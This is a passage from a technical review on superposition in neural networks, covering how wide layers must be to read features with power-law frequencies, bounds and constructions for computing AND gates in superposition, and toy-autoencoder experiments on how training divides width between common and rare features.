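Variation in the number of active features has a larger effect than a comparison with the earlier table suggests, because exp(−d/(8K)) is only an upper bound on the false-alarm rate. If every input had exactly ten active features, the exact normal probabilities would give a required width of about 900 dimensions at α = 0 and 1,110 at α = 1. Letting the number vary raises these widths by 36% and 40%.

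For large K, the variation multiplies the width from the simple formula by about 1 + log(1/(δp_i))/(2K). The simple formula is therefore accurate only when K is much larger than the logarithm, which is between 14 and 17 for the rarest feature in these examples. With K = 100 and the same logarithms, the correction would increase the width by about 7% to 8%.

The adjusted lengths are also no longer quite optimal. At α = 1, the feature of rank 1,000 would need only about 715 dimensions, while the rarest feature needs 940. The rarest feature's false-alarm limit is so strict that exceptionally crowded inputs matter more, so its direction should be even longer than the formula gives.

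A decoder can also adapt to crowded inputs. Li and colleagues show that, for a given activation vector h, the readings of inactive features are independent normal variables with standard deviation ‖h‖/√d. Thresholds proportional to ‖h‖ therefore keep the false-alarm rate the same on every input. Dividing h by its length before applying fixed thresholds has the same effect. With either method, the decoder misses more features on crowded inputs.

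### Power allocation in sparse superposition codes

Engineers have studied a similar problem in communication. A sparse superposition code sends a message as the sum of a few columns of a random matrix, and the receiver must identify those columns from a noisy version of the sum. The columns correspond to feature directions, and the squared length of each direction corresponds to the power used to send its column.

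*Toward Fast Reliable Communication at Rates Near Capacity with Gaussian Noise* (Barron and Joseph, 2010) compares equal and unequal power. Let P be the total signal power and σ² the noise power. With equal power, the paper's fast decoder works at rates up to ½ · P/(P + σ²), which is below the channel's capacity of ½ log(1 + P/σ²). If signal and noise are equally strong, the decoder's limit is 0.25 nats and the capacity is 0.35. If the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, the limit is 0.47 and the capacity is 1.39. With unequal power and more decoding steps, the achievable rate comes close to capacity.

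The benefit of unequal power depends on the decoder and the noise. *Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability for R < C* (2012) reports that equal power works better when the signal is weak compared with the noise. In *Capacity-achieving Sparse Superposition Codes via Approximate Message Passing Decoding*, Rush, Greig and Venkataramanan (2015) prove that another iterative decoder, approximate message passing, reaches capacity in the limit with a suitable power allocation. *Approximate message-passing decoder and capacity-achieving sparse superposition codes* (2015) reports that the same decoder appears to fall short of capacity with equal power and a uniform random matrix.

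These results support the idea that unequal lengths can make better use of a fixed number of dimensions, but for a different reason. The codes send all messages with equal probability, so all columns are equally common, unlike features. Unequal power helps because the decoder can identify the strongest columns first, subtract them, and then find the weaker ones with less interference. A one-step probe can't do this, though a network could do something similar over several layers. It would then make sense to give the longest directions to the features the network decodes first, which need not be the rare ones.

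Greig and Venkataramanan (2017), in *Techniques for Improving the Finite Length Performance of Sparse Superposition Codes*, found that the construction of these codes that reaches capacity as code length grows has high error rates at practical lengths. They use an iterative algorithm to choose the powers instead. The lengths calculated for K = 10 probably need a similar correction.

### What a proof would need

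The formulas for unequal frequencies are calculations, not published theorems. Both published results above assume equal frequencies, and Li and colleagues' result also assumes that k grows without limit.

The proof by Ivanitskiy and colleagues looks easier to adapt because it treats each feature separately and then adds up the error probabilities, but the obvious adaptation fails. The proof bounds the interference variance on every probe by p‖W‖², the largest value it could have in any direction. With unequal frequencies, the corresponding bound is at least the frequency of the most common feature, because a probe could point along that feature's direction. At α = 1 that frequency is 0.695, about 90 times the typical variance of 0.0076 at a width of 1,319.

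A proof would instead have to show that the sum of p_jℓ_j²⟨u_i, u_j⟩² is close to V/d for every feature i, where u_i is the direction of feature i scaled to length one. When directions are random, this holds for most features but fails for a few out of a million. At a width of 1,319, the feature that overlaps most with the most common one has an overlap of about 0.13. Without a correction for average interference, that feature's readings shift by 0.13 on 70% of inputs. An upward shift causes far too many false positives if the feature is rare. Subtracting the average interference, as in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' threshold, removes most of the shift, and probes that avoid common features remove all of it.

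The proof would also need to limit the total squared length of the active features on nearly every input. Independence is enough for this if K is large compared with the logarithms and no single feature contributes much of V. Without independence, the required width also depends on how strongly the features are correlated. The directions must also not depend on which features occur together. Training could break this assumption by separating the directions of features that often occur together or by giving related features similar directions.

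## Computing new features from stored ones

Each probe takes one neuron, so reading all million features in the running example takes a million neurons. A network with narrow layers doesn't have that many, so it has to use computation in superposition, which means combining stored features and writing the results back into overlapping directions without giving each feature its own neuron.

The usual test case is the AND gate, which outputs 1 if two given features, such as "is in French" and "mentions a dog", are both active. A single neuron can compute this gate as ReLU(x_i + x_j − 1), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Computing m′ gates with far fewer than m′ neurons is the hard part. Storing m′ features can take as few as O(log m′) neurons, but Adler and Shavit prove that computing m′ gates takes Ω(√(m′ log m′)) neurons and Ω(m′ log m′) parameters (weights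 and biases).

### The counting argument

The proof uses one fixed architecture, and its parameters determine which task the network computes. If two tasks had the same parameters, the network would compute the same function for both and get at least one of them wrong. A family of F tasks therefore needs F different parameter settings, and almost all of those settings take at least log₂ F bits to describe.

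To get a large family, Adler and Shavit fix a set of m′ pairs and let the gates appear at the outputs in any order. There are m′! orders, so specifying one takes log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′. A network with a fixed number of n × n weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds a number of bits proportional to n². So n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′).

For a million gates, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits. Holding that many bits in a single square matrix with 8 bits per weight takes at least 1,520 neurons. A hundred times as many gates would need at least 17,700 neurons, whereas the width needed to store features grows with log m and would rise by only a third for the same increase in the number of features.

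The bound holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. Inputs with two active features are enough to prove it. It also applies to a network that moves features to new positions without combining them. But the bound is for a whole family of tasks, and a particular task in the family may have a much shorter description.

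The error-free bound depends heavily on whether the order of the outputs is fixed. If the gates may appear in any order, the number of tasks is the number of ways to choose m′ pairs from the P = m(m − 1)/2 available, and the bound is of order m′ log(P/m′) bits. When there is a gate for every pair, there is only one choice and this bound is zero, so all the bits required with a fixed order come from putting each result in its assigned place.

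The argument also covers networks that make errors. If a network errs at random on each input with probability below one half, repeated runs are enough to recover the right answer. Systematic errors are harder to handle, because the network is always wrong on the same inputs, which make up a share ε of the total. Two tasks can then be told apart only if their correct outputs differ on more than 2ε of the inputs. For any fixed ε below 1/2, Adler and Shavit find at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orderings that all differ this much, so the bound remains of order m′ log m′. For unordered gates with errors, they prove a weaker bound of order m′ bits, for ε below 1/8 and at most half of all pairs.

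The proof uses m′ equally weighted inputs, one for each gate, with only that gate's two features active. If it instead used all inputs with two active features, and only a small share of pairs had gates, most inputs would turn on no gate, and a network that always outputs zeros would almost always be right.

### Common and rare pairs

As with storage, the bound holds for any feature frequencies if every output must be correct on every input. If only the average error matters, the network can drop gates on rare feature pairs.

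Independent features i and j are both active with probability p_i · p_j. A million features form 5 × 10^11 pairs. With K = 10, an average of about 50 pairs are active per input at all three values of α. At α = 1, the two most common features are both active on 24% of inputs, and the two rarest on one input in 2 × 10^12.

The effective number of pairs, calculated from entropy in the same way as for single features, is about half the square of the effective number of features. The next table uses the power-law formula to calculate this number and the share of gates that the network can drop if it drops the rarest pairs first.

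| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of pairs | 5 × 10^11 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^7 |
| Droppable if 10% of pair activity may be missed | 10% | 29% | 98.8% |
| Droppable if all gates must be right on 99% of inputs | 0.02% | 0.08% | 3.4% |

Frequencies are more unequal among pairs of features than among single features. At α = 1, a layer that is allowed to miss 10% of activity can drop 76% of the features but almost 99% of the pairs. Dropping gates also saves more than dropping features did in storage, because the number of neurons grows with the square root of the number of gates, not just its logarithm.

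### The counting bound with unequal weights

Adler and Shavit's proof extends to inputs with unequal weights, though this extension is a calculation, not a published theorem. Each of the m′ inputs has a weight equal to its gate's share of all pair activity, and the network may be wrong on inputs with a total weight of ε. Let N be the smallest number of gates that together supply a share 1 − 2ε of the activity.

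If two orders agree on that much weight, they put at least N gates in the same positions. For any given order, at most m′!/N! orders match it in that many positions. We can therefore choose at least N! orders such that any two differ on a weight of more than 2ε, so the parameters need at least log₂(N!) bits. With equal weights, N is (1 − 2ε)m′, as in the published result.

This table gives the resulting lower limits on the number of neurons in a network with a gate for every pair, assuming 8 bits per weight and a single square matrix.

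| Weight of inputs that may be wrong, ε | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 1% | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 700,000 |
| 5% | 1.4 million | 1.3 million | 150,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 570,000 | 3,200 |

Under Zipf's law, the limit depends heavily on the error allowance. At equal frequencies it hardly changes until the allowance is large.

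The effective number of pairs doesn't appear in this calculation. At α = 1, N equals the effective number, 6 × 10^7, only when ε is about 16%. For a smaller ε, the effective number gives a valid but weaker limit, and for a larger ε it gives a limit that the argument doesn't support. Entropy measures the information needed to specify which pair is active on an input, and common pairs need little because they are easy to guess. The counting bound measures the information needed to describe the wiring, which is about as many bits for a rare gate as for a common one. Using the effective number directly in the bound would require a proof that the number of bits needed to describe a gate's wiring depends on how often the gate is active.

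A proof would also have to cover ordinary inputs, which have about ten active features instead of two. It could measure error by the expected number of wrong outputs. If two gates swap places, the outputs change whenever exactly one of the gates is active, so a similar argument should work with different constants.

### Gates with their own sets of neurons

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches their lower bound, with O(√m′ log m′) neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. It makes no errors on inputs with at most two active features.

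In the simplest version, each gate has a random set of neurons called an output channel. Each of the gate's two features, when active, sends a 1 to every neuron in the channel. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so one active feature brings it only to 0 and both together bring it to 1. Channels overlap, which produces noise. The network averages over each channel to reduce the noise, then writes the results into new random codes and rounds them to 0 or 1. The rounding removes the remaining noise, so the network can repeat the process over any number of layers.

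The restriction to two active features is severe. Allowing v active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order v · 2^v · log m. In the running example, 99% of inputs have at most 18 active features, and at v = 18 this factor is about 65 million, ignoring constant factors.

A feature that takes part in many gates causes a further problem because it must write to many channels. Adler and Shavit call a feature light if it takes part in at most m′^(1/4) gates, and heavy otherwise. For a gate with two heavy features, they replace the output channel with input channels. Each feature uses one random set of neurons for all its gates, and the gate reads the neurons its two features share.

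Gates with one light and one heavy feature need a mix of the two methods. In this part of the network, any feature with more than √m′ gates gets input neurons that no other feature uses. If two such features were active at once, they would turn on a constant fraction of the neurons, so an extra neuron detects this and switches off this part of the network. Hänni and colleagues also treat highly connected features separately by dividing the gates into groups in which no feature has too many gates.

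These methods deal with features that take part in unequal numbers of gates, not features with unequal frequencies. A feature's number of gates and its frequency can vary independently, so a feature that is almost never active can still take part in thousands of gates. In the running example, when every pair of features has a gate, each feature takes part in 999,999 gates, whatever its frequency.

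Dropping the gates for rare pairs replaces unequal pair frequencies with unequal numbers of gates per feature. At α = 1, the 6 billion most common pairs supply 90% of the pair activity. If the network keeps only their gates, each of the 1,600 most common features still has a gate with every other feature, but the rarest feature has only about 1,600 gates. Adler and Shavit's methods could then handle the unequal connections, and by their formula the smaller set of gates would need about one-eleventh as many neurons.

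### Neurons connected to random features

Hänni and colleagues use a simpler design, in which the wiring doesn't depend on which gates are wanted. Each feature is connected to each neuron with a small probability r, and each neuron has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of its features are. To read the AND of features i and j, a probe averages the neurons connected to both. If both features are active, all these neurons output at least 1. If only one is, the average stays low, because only a small share of the neurons have another active feature and the rest output 0.

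When each feature has its own input, and the error and the limit k on the number of active features are fixed, a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log m is enough for all m(m − 1)/2 gates. With n neurons, r is log² m/√n, so each pair shares about log⁴ m neurons. The largest error is of order k² log² m/√n, so k has to stay well below the fourth root of n. The result is for very large m. Its proof uses on the order of log⁸ m neurons, and log⁸ m is more than a billion when m is a million.

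The counting bound requires far more neurons for the same gates, but it applies to networks that put each result in an assigned place. In this construction, the results only have to be readable by probes, and the probes contain the information about which gate is which. The probes' weights aren't counted as part of the construction, though a later layer that used all the gates at once would need them.

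If the features are in superposition at the input, each neuron also picks up readout errors. Suppose the stored vector has d dimensions, the next layer has about d neurons, and r is about 1/√d. Each neuron then adds up the readouts of about m/√d features. Each readout has an error of about 1/√d with a random sign, so the total error is about √m/d^(3/4), which is small only when d is larger than m^(2/3). This agrees with the width of Õ(m^(2/3)) in the paper's abstract, where Õ omits powers of log m. The theorem in the body instead gives Õ(√m) for a suitable choice of feature directions.

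### Correcting errors between layers

Errors would grow quickly if the network fed these readouts into another layer of gates. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each layer of gates. It adds each feature's readout, with random signs, to about √(d/k) randomly chosen neurons. Each neuron then uses a few ReLUs to round its total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, which removes any error smaller than 1/3.

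Each neuron in this layer receives about m/√(dk) readouts. As before, when k is fixed, their combined error is small enough to round away only if m is at most of order d^(3/2). By alternating the two kinds of layer, a network of width d and depth 2L can therefore carry out a circuit L layers deep and Õ(d^(3/2)) gates wide. The output is accurate on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Adler and Shavit's construction handles nearly d² gates, but it makes stricter assumptions about the number of active features.

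The limit on active features applies at every layer of the circuit, and the width also grows in proportion to k². Ten active features form 45 active pairs, and 18 form 153. A circuit that stored the AND of every pair would therefore soon have too many active features, even though a single layer can make all those ANDs readable.

### When one feature is active on most inputs

The theorem for the single layer covers every input with at most k active features, so it holds for any feature frequencies. As calculated earlier, frequencies that follow Zipf's law hardly change the k that a layer needs. But a smaller network that relies on typical inputs can have trouble with very common features.

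Suppose the running example has 250,000 neurons, each feature has its own input, and r is 1%. Each pair of features then shares about 25 neurons. At α = 1, the most common feature is active on 70% of inputs and connects to about 2,500 neurons. When it is active, it cancels the bias of all these neurons, so any other active feature turns on the ones it connects to. Each of these neurons is active on about 6% of inputs, compared with 0.4% for each of the rest, and the most common feature is almost always active when they are.

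For most pairs this does little harm, because the most common feature connects to only about 1% of the neurons the pair shares. But for about 200 of the 5 × 10^11 pairs, it connects by chance to at least half of the shared neurons. The readout for such a pair gives a false positive when the most common feature is active with only one member of the pair. If the members have ranks i and j, there are about i + j false positives for each correct detection, or about 2,000 when both ranks are near 1,000. If all features were equally frequent, a third feature with the same connections would cause only two false positives per correct detection.

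These pairs add almost nothing to the total number of errors, so the problem matters only if every gate needs good precision.

One solution is to leave very common features out of the random wiring and give them dedicated neurons. Suppose that the most common feature has its own dimension, so that the next layer can read its value x_1 exactly. For each coordinate h_c of the stored vector h, a dedicated neuron computes

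ReLU(h_c + 2C·x_1 − C),

where C is larger than any coordinate. If the feature is inactive, the sum is negative and the neuron outputs zero. If it is active, the neuron outputs h_c + C, and the next layer can subtract C·x_1. The block of neurons therefore holds a copy of h when the feature is active and zeros when it isn't. A probe that reads feature j from h can read the AND of feature j and the most common feature from this block.

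A block of about 1,000 neurons handles all 999,999 gates that involve the most common feature, which account for 13% of all pair activity. Ten such blocks, one for each of the ten most common features, would handle 36% of pair activity. A block for the 100th most common feature would add only about 0.1%.

Dedicated neurons also don't fully solve the false-alarm problem. With the ten most common features removed from the random wiring, the eleventh can still cause about 180 false alarms per correct detection for an unlucky pair with ranks near 1,000. Adding shared neurons is a more general solution. Increasing their number from 250,000 to 350,000 reduces the expected number of pairs that have the most common feature on at least half of their neurons from 200 to 0.06, and the reduction is the same for every other feature. So dedicated neurons make sense for a few features that are active on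 a large share of inputs, but not for the other features in a power-law distribution.

### The width needed to read pairs directly

Li and colleagues calculate how wide the stored vector must be if every pair of features has its own output neuron. They don't limit the number of these neurons, so the widths they calculate measure how readable the gates are, not the resources needed to compute them. The directions and supports are random, as in their results for single features, and each output neuron compares the sum of its two features' readings with a threshold.

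Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two features are active. As before, the largest interference on a reading is about λ₁σ among the k active features and λ₀σ among the inactive ones, where σ = √(k/d), λ₁ = √(2 log k) and λ₀ = √(2 log(m − k)). The sum is therefore at most about 1 + (λ₁ + λ₀)σ when one feature is active, and at least about 2 − 2λ₁σ when both are. A threshold can separate these two cases if (3λ₁ + λ₀)σ is less than 1, which requires a width d of more than about k(3λ₁ + λ₀)².

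At this width, all outputs are correct on almost all random inputs. Keeping the expected number of errors small requires a larger width. That number depends only on the error probability of each pair, so the k(m − k) pairs with one active feature count as if their interference were independent, even though their errors tend to occur together, as described earlier. The table gives all four thresholds, with values for ten active features out of a million.

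| | Threshold at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs correct | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² = 2,192 | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² = 1,368 |
| Few expected errors | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) = 2,579 | 2k(√2·λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² = 1,518 |

These values are approximate because the formulas become exact only as k and m/k grow. When log m is much larger than log k, the widths in the first row approach 8k log m and 2k log m, and those in the second row approach 16k log m and 4k log m. One simulation used 1,024 active features out of about 10^12, at a width 35% above the finite-size value for the best threshold. A near-optimal threshold gave fully correct outputs in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, compared with 2 trials for a threshold of 3/2.

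Reading single features takes only 548 dimensions in the running example. A network could therefore save width by first reading every feature and then computing exact ANDs, but the first step would need a million neurons.

Both rows of the table still apply, on average over the random directions, when frequencies are unequal and k features are active. The earlier symmetry argument still works because every pair has a gate with the same rule. The argument again does not cover precision.

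For precision, the rarity of the pair itself matters less than one might expect. Almost all false alarms for a pair occur when one of its features is already active, so the false alarms are rare too. With a threshold of 3/2, an inactive gate with one active feature gives a false alarm with probability of at most about exp(−d/(16K)). To have at most δ false alarms per true occurrence, the layer needs approximately

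d ≥ 16K log((1/p_i + 1/p_j)/δ).

With δ = 0.1, the rarest pair needs about 2,320 dimensions at α = 0, 2,430 at α = 0.5 and 2,750 at α = 1. Zipf's law (α = 1) increases the width by 18%, close to the increase for single features with equal lengths and halfway thresholds. Variation in the number of active features would raise these widths, as it would for single features.

### Whether trained networks compute in superposition

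The constructions show what a network could do, but researchers disagree about whether small trained networks do it. Adler and Shavit cite later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), *Towards combinatorial interpretability of neural computation*, in which output channels emerged in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*, by Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), however, argues for another explanation of a related result called compressed computation, in which small models appear to compute more functions than they have neurons. Shi and colleagues cover the dispute as a separate topic in their survey.

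Hänni and colleagues prove that a probe can read the AND of every pair of features from an untrained layer with random weights, if the layer is wide enough. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a network learned to compute the AND or that later layers use it. Evidence for computation in superposition would have to come from the learned weights, or from changing the activations and observing what happens to the output.

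A low loss is weak evidence as well, especially when frequencies are unequal. Consider a network with 4 million neurons on a task with 125,000 times as many gates as neurons. At α = 1, it could capture half of all pair activity without any superposition by assigning each neuron to one of the most common pairs and ignoring the rest. Under equal frequencies, the same network would capture only 0.0008%. A fair test should therefore compare the trained network with one that has the same number of neurons and uses each for one of the most common gates.

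## How trained toy models divide width between common and rare features

The calculations so far describe what a layer could do with well-chosen directions, probes and thresholds. Training instead adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which can fall while many features stay unreadable. Researchers have studied this in small autoencoders, where they know every feature and its frequency.

### The toy autoencoder and its loss

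Most of the experiments use the model of Elhage and colleagues. A linear encoder stores the input as h, the sum of the feature directions multiplied by the features' strengths. A decoder then computes one output per feature,

y_i = ReLU(⟨w_i, h⟩ + b_i),

where b_i is a bias. The decoder is tied to the encoder, meaning that the probe for feature i is the feature's own direction w_i. Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimize the squared errors (y_i − x_i)², averaged over inputs.

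The toy model's output layer is a set of linear probes, each with its own threshold, that must reproduce a feature's strength as well as its presence. If only feature i is active and its direction has length ℓ_i, its output is ℓ_i²x_i + b_i when that is positive. The length therefore has to stay fairly close to one.

Squared error gives common features more weight without any explicit instruction to do so. Suppose that the strength of an active feature is uniform between 0 and 2. A model that ignores feature i does best to output the constant p_i, and its average error on that feature is

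(4/3)p_i − p_i².

The loss from ignoring a rare feature is almost proportional to the feature's frequency. In the running example at α = 1, ignoring the feature of rank 1,000 adds as much loss as ignoring about a thousand features near rank 1,000,000.

### The transition at equal frequencies

Guo and colleagues trained this model on 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active, and varied the width. In narrow layers the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguishes them. The directions in the first group have a length of around one, while those in the second shrink almost to zero. As the layer gets wider, more features join the first group, until all the directions have nearly the same length. The critical width is the smallest width with a single group. The model represents all the features at widths of 350 and above.

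To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues use the participation ratio,

r = (Σ ℓ_i²)² / Σ ℓ_i⁴.

If some features share the same length and the rest have length zero, r is the number of features with nonzero length. It has the same formula as the inverse of Σ q_i² in the entropy calculations, with squared lengths in place of frequencies. The count exceeds the width even in narrow layers, so the model uses superposition on both sides of the transition.

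Their explanation assumes that r features have directions of equal length and equal biases, and that the other m − r have no direction at all. It treats the interference on each readout as normal, with variance

(active represented features) × (4/3) × (r − d)/(d(r − 1)).

The last factor is the lower limit on mean squared overlap from the probe calculations, with r in place of m. For large r, this limit is close to the value for random directions, so they call this the random-projection approximation. They find the length and bias that give the lowest loss for each r, then choose the best r.

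The result simplifies when K is large but much smaller than the width and the number of features. An ignored feature costs about (4/3)K/m, and a represented one costs about

(2/3) · K²r log(m/K)/(m²d).

The second cost contains r because every represented feature adds interference to all the others. The total cost of r represented features therefore grows as r², while the saving grows only as r. The loss is lowest at r = md/(K log(m/K)), and this reaches m when

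d = K log(m/K).

The critical width thus scales like K log(m/K), the compressed-sensing bound for ℓ1 minimization. For the experiment with K = 50 active features, this formula gives 265 dimensions, somewhat below the 350 at which Guo and colleagues report full representation. When they divide the width by K log(m/K), the transitions for different values of K line up.

Far below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from ignored features, so it is proportional to K and hardly depends on the width. Far above the critical width, it falls as 1/d and grows roughly as K². The full approximation, evaluated numerically, matches the trained models closely but slightly overestimates the loss in wide layers. This is because training finds directions whose interference is rarely large and positive, so less of it gets past the bias than if it were normally distributed.

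The simple formula is less reliable for the constant in front of K log(m/K), which equals 1 only when strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The formula predicts that the critical width shrinks to zero as the strengths become equal, so Boolean features would have no transition. In experiments with K = 16, the critical width instead rises as the strengths become more equal, as the numerical version correctly predicts.

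### Represented features can be unreadable

At the critical width, the model counts as representing every feature, but its loss under the simple formula is still half of what it would be if the model ignored them all.

This is far from reliable readout. In a calculation with the same numbers (10,000 Boolean features, 50 of them active, and a width of 350) and random directions of length one, probes detect only about a quarter of the active features, even if each uses the threshold that minimizes its errors. By Li and colleagues' formula for equal frequencies, a threshold readout needs about 2,500 dimensions to identify exactly which features are active.

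The activations may still contain enough information. By the earlier formula, the threshold for ℓ1 minimization in this case is about 310 dimensions if the decoder knows that strengths are never negative. So a linear program might nearly be able to decode a layer at the critical width, even if the layer's own decoder can't read most of it. The participation ratio doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the lengths of the directions.

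### Unequal frequencies

Guo and colleagues then gave the 10,000 features power-law frequencies, with K = 10. A larger α raises the critical width and lowers the loss.

As the layer widens, common features gain directions before rare ones, because representing a feature reduces the loss in proportion to its frequency, while its readout picks up interference on every input. A rarer feature needs a more negative bias to block this interference, and that bias makes the output less accurate when the feature is active. Probes with equal-length directions behaved similarly, since the rarest feature determined the required width, which was larger when frequencies followed Zipf's law.

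The experiments cover a limited range of α because no frequency can exceed one. With 10,000 features, α must be below 0.995 at K = 10 and below 0.70 at K = 50. Guo and colleagues reduced K to 1 to test steeper laws. As α increases, the two groups of lengths move closer together, and by α = 2 they have merged even in narrow layers. Length then varies continuously with rank, with no clear boundary between represented and ignored features. Guo and colleagues find a well-defined transition only up to α of about 1, so Zipf's law (α = 1) is at the edge of that range.

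In narrow layers, the loss falls as α increases because the ignored features are rare and supply little of the activity. In wide layers, the simple formula for the loss depends only on the average frequency, so it predicts no change. The measured loss still falls because the model gives common features more of the width.

Guo and colleagues measure each feature's share with a leverage score h_i between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and the scores of all features add up to d. The squared overlaps between feature i and all the others add up to approximately 1/h_i − 1, so a larger share means less interference. In models trained at α = 0.2, more frequent features have larger shares, less negative biases and shorter directions.

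A calculation that assumes small differences in frequency predicts the direction of all three effects. It also predicts that the loss falls in proportion to the sum of (p_i − K/m)². However, it overestimates the size of the effects. The differences aren't small even at α = 0.2, where the most common feature is five times as frequent as the average one.

### Direction lengths

In these wide layers, rarer features have longer directions, as in the earlier calculation that equalizes probe precision, but training seems to produce a much smaller difference. For 10,000 features with K = 10 and α = 0.2, equal precision with halfway thresholds requires the rarest feature's direction to be about 11% longer than the most common one's. Applying Guo and colleagues' wide-layer length formula to each frequency separately gives a difference of about 2% at a width of 1,000. The 2% figure is a rough estimate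 that ignores the unequal shares of width, so the true difference may be larger.

Lengths stay close together because the decoder is tied to the encoder. A direction that is 11% too long makes the feature's reading about 23% too large, which adds squared error every time the feature is active. A little extra length helps only because it offsets the negative bias. The probes in the earlier calculation had a fixed length, independent of the feature directions, and their readings only had to fall on the correct side of a threshold. A network with separate encoder and decoder weights could lengthen the rare directions and scale the readings back down.

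### How the loss falls with width

Liu and colleagues use the same autoencoder to study how quickly the loss falls as the layer widens. They control superposition with weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With enough weight decay, the model represents only about as many features as it has dimensions, which they call weak superposition. Negative weight decay pulls the length of every direction towards one, and the model then represents nearly all the features, which is strong superposition. Most of their models have 1,000 features, K = 1 and widths from 10 to 100, and a few have 10,240 features and widths up to 1,024.

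Under weak superposition, the loss is about 4/3 times the total frequency of the ignored features. If the model represents the d most common features, this total falls as 1/d^(α−1) when α is above 1, but only logarithmically when α = 1. In the running example, widening such a layer from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would reduce the ignored features' share of activity from 48% to 43%.

Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, and the mean squared overlap between directions scales as 1/d, where d is the width. In the larger models, the loss falls as a power of the width, with an exponent of 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially decreasing frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for linearly decreasing frequencies. The frequency distribution therefore matters little unless it is very steep.

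For steep power laws, the exponent rises to about 2(α − 1), which exceeds 1 when α is above 1.5. To explain this, Liu and colleagues conjecture that the d²/2 most common features come close to having overlaps of equal size between every pair, and contribute little loss. At most d(d + 1)/2 directions in d dimensions can have exactly equal overlaps, apart from sign. The loss would then come mainly from the remaining features, whose total frequency falls as 1/d^(2(α−1)).

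They tested the idea on models with widths from 50 to 150, where d²/2 is more than the 1,000 features, so no features remain outside the arrangement. If the idea is right, the exponent should stay near 1. It still rose for α above 1.5, though by less than 2(α − 1), so they conclude that the idea is too simple. Overlaps probably shrink gradually as features become more frequent, without a sharp boundary at d²/2.

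Two of their findings differ from those of Guo and colleagues. More frequent features tend to have longer directions rather than shorter ones. In their test at α = 1 and a width of 63, the loss is roughly proportional to K, whereas under the wide-layer formula for equal frequencies it grows approximately as K². The two groups used different frequencies and different weight decay, and neither paper shows which of these is responsible.

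### The exponent in language models

To compare the toy model with real ones, Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature. The token's direction is its row in the final weight matrix, which turns activations into predictions of the next token. They examine four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token has a direction of nonzero length, so the models are in strong superposition by this measure. The mean squared overlap between directions falls roughly as 1/d, where d is the width, although the data are noisy.

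They then fitted the models' losses on four text datasets with

loss = C/d^a + a constant for each combination of model family and dataset.

The constants account for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width, such as the inherent unpredictability of text. All the models share C and the exponent a, so the fit has 18 parameters. It gives a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06.

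An exponent near 1 fits strong superposition much better than a model that leaves out rare tokens. Token frequencies have an α of about 1, so the loss of such a model would fall only logarithmically. The exponent is weaker evidence that interference causes the decline, because wider language models are also deeper and have more parameters, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss related to depth could fall at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues treat the match as a reason to test whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics.

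The loss exponent also does not give the number of features that a layer can hold. Under strong superposition at equal frequencies, doubling the width d halves the loss but squares the number of features that can be read with a halfway threshold, because that number grows as exp(d/(8K)). Without superposition, at α = 1.5, doubling the width doubles the number of features and reduces the loss by only 29%. Inferring a feature count from a loss curve would require knowing the frequencies, the decoder and the number of errors allowed.

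### Small experiments and correlated features

In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) trained models with five features in two dimensions, using eight random seeds for each setting. With unequal frequencies, the models never represented all five features and often represented about three. For a larger version with 80 features in 20 dimensions, Jain used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the feature vectors' squared lengths, as a proxy for the number of represented features. The norm was 7.55 for equal frequencies and between 4.98 and 6.6 for unequal ones.

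If every represented feature had length one, these values would correspond to 57 features and between 25 and 44 features. But a few long directions can give the same norm as many short ones, and the value for equal frequencies comes from a single sparsity level. The result agrees with the higher critical width that Guo and colleagues found, but it is too small and indirect to add much support.

In an apparent contradiction, Jain's models dropped some of the most frequent features when all features were equally important. A commenter suggested that the bias can predict a feature that is present on nearly every input. The formula for ignored features supports this explanation. With strengths uniform between 0 and 1, the loss from ignoring a feature is p/3 − p²/4, which peaks at p = 2/3. Ignoring a feature that is always active adds no more loss than ignoring one with a frequency of 1/3, and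 representing it would cause interference on every input. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues at α = 0.2, all frequencies are around 0.005 or lower, so the p²/4 term hardly matters.

Correlations can change how a model stores common features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines an autoencoder of width 800 trained on word data. The 522 most frequent words are in what the paper calls linear superposition, where the model can use correlations between words by overlapping their directions. The other 4,073 are in nonlinear superposition, which depends more on filtering out interference. Groups of related words also separate at different widths. At one width, the months of the year have perpendicular directions while the Roman numerals still overlap in an ordered pattern.

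Guo and colleagues tested a simpler kind of correlation by making the number of active features per input more variable while keeping all frequencies equal. With K = 20, more variation increased both the critical width and the loss in wide layers. Inputs with many active features therefore take up width in trained models, as they did in the probe calculations.

### Effects of the optimizer and the loss

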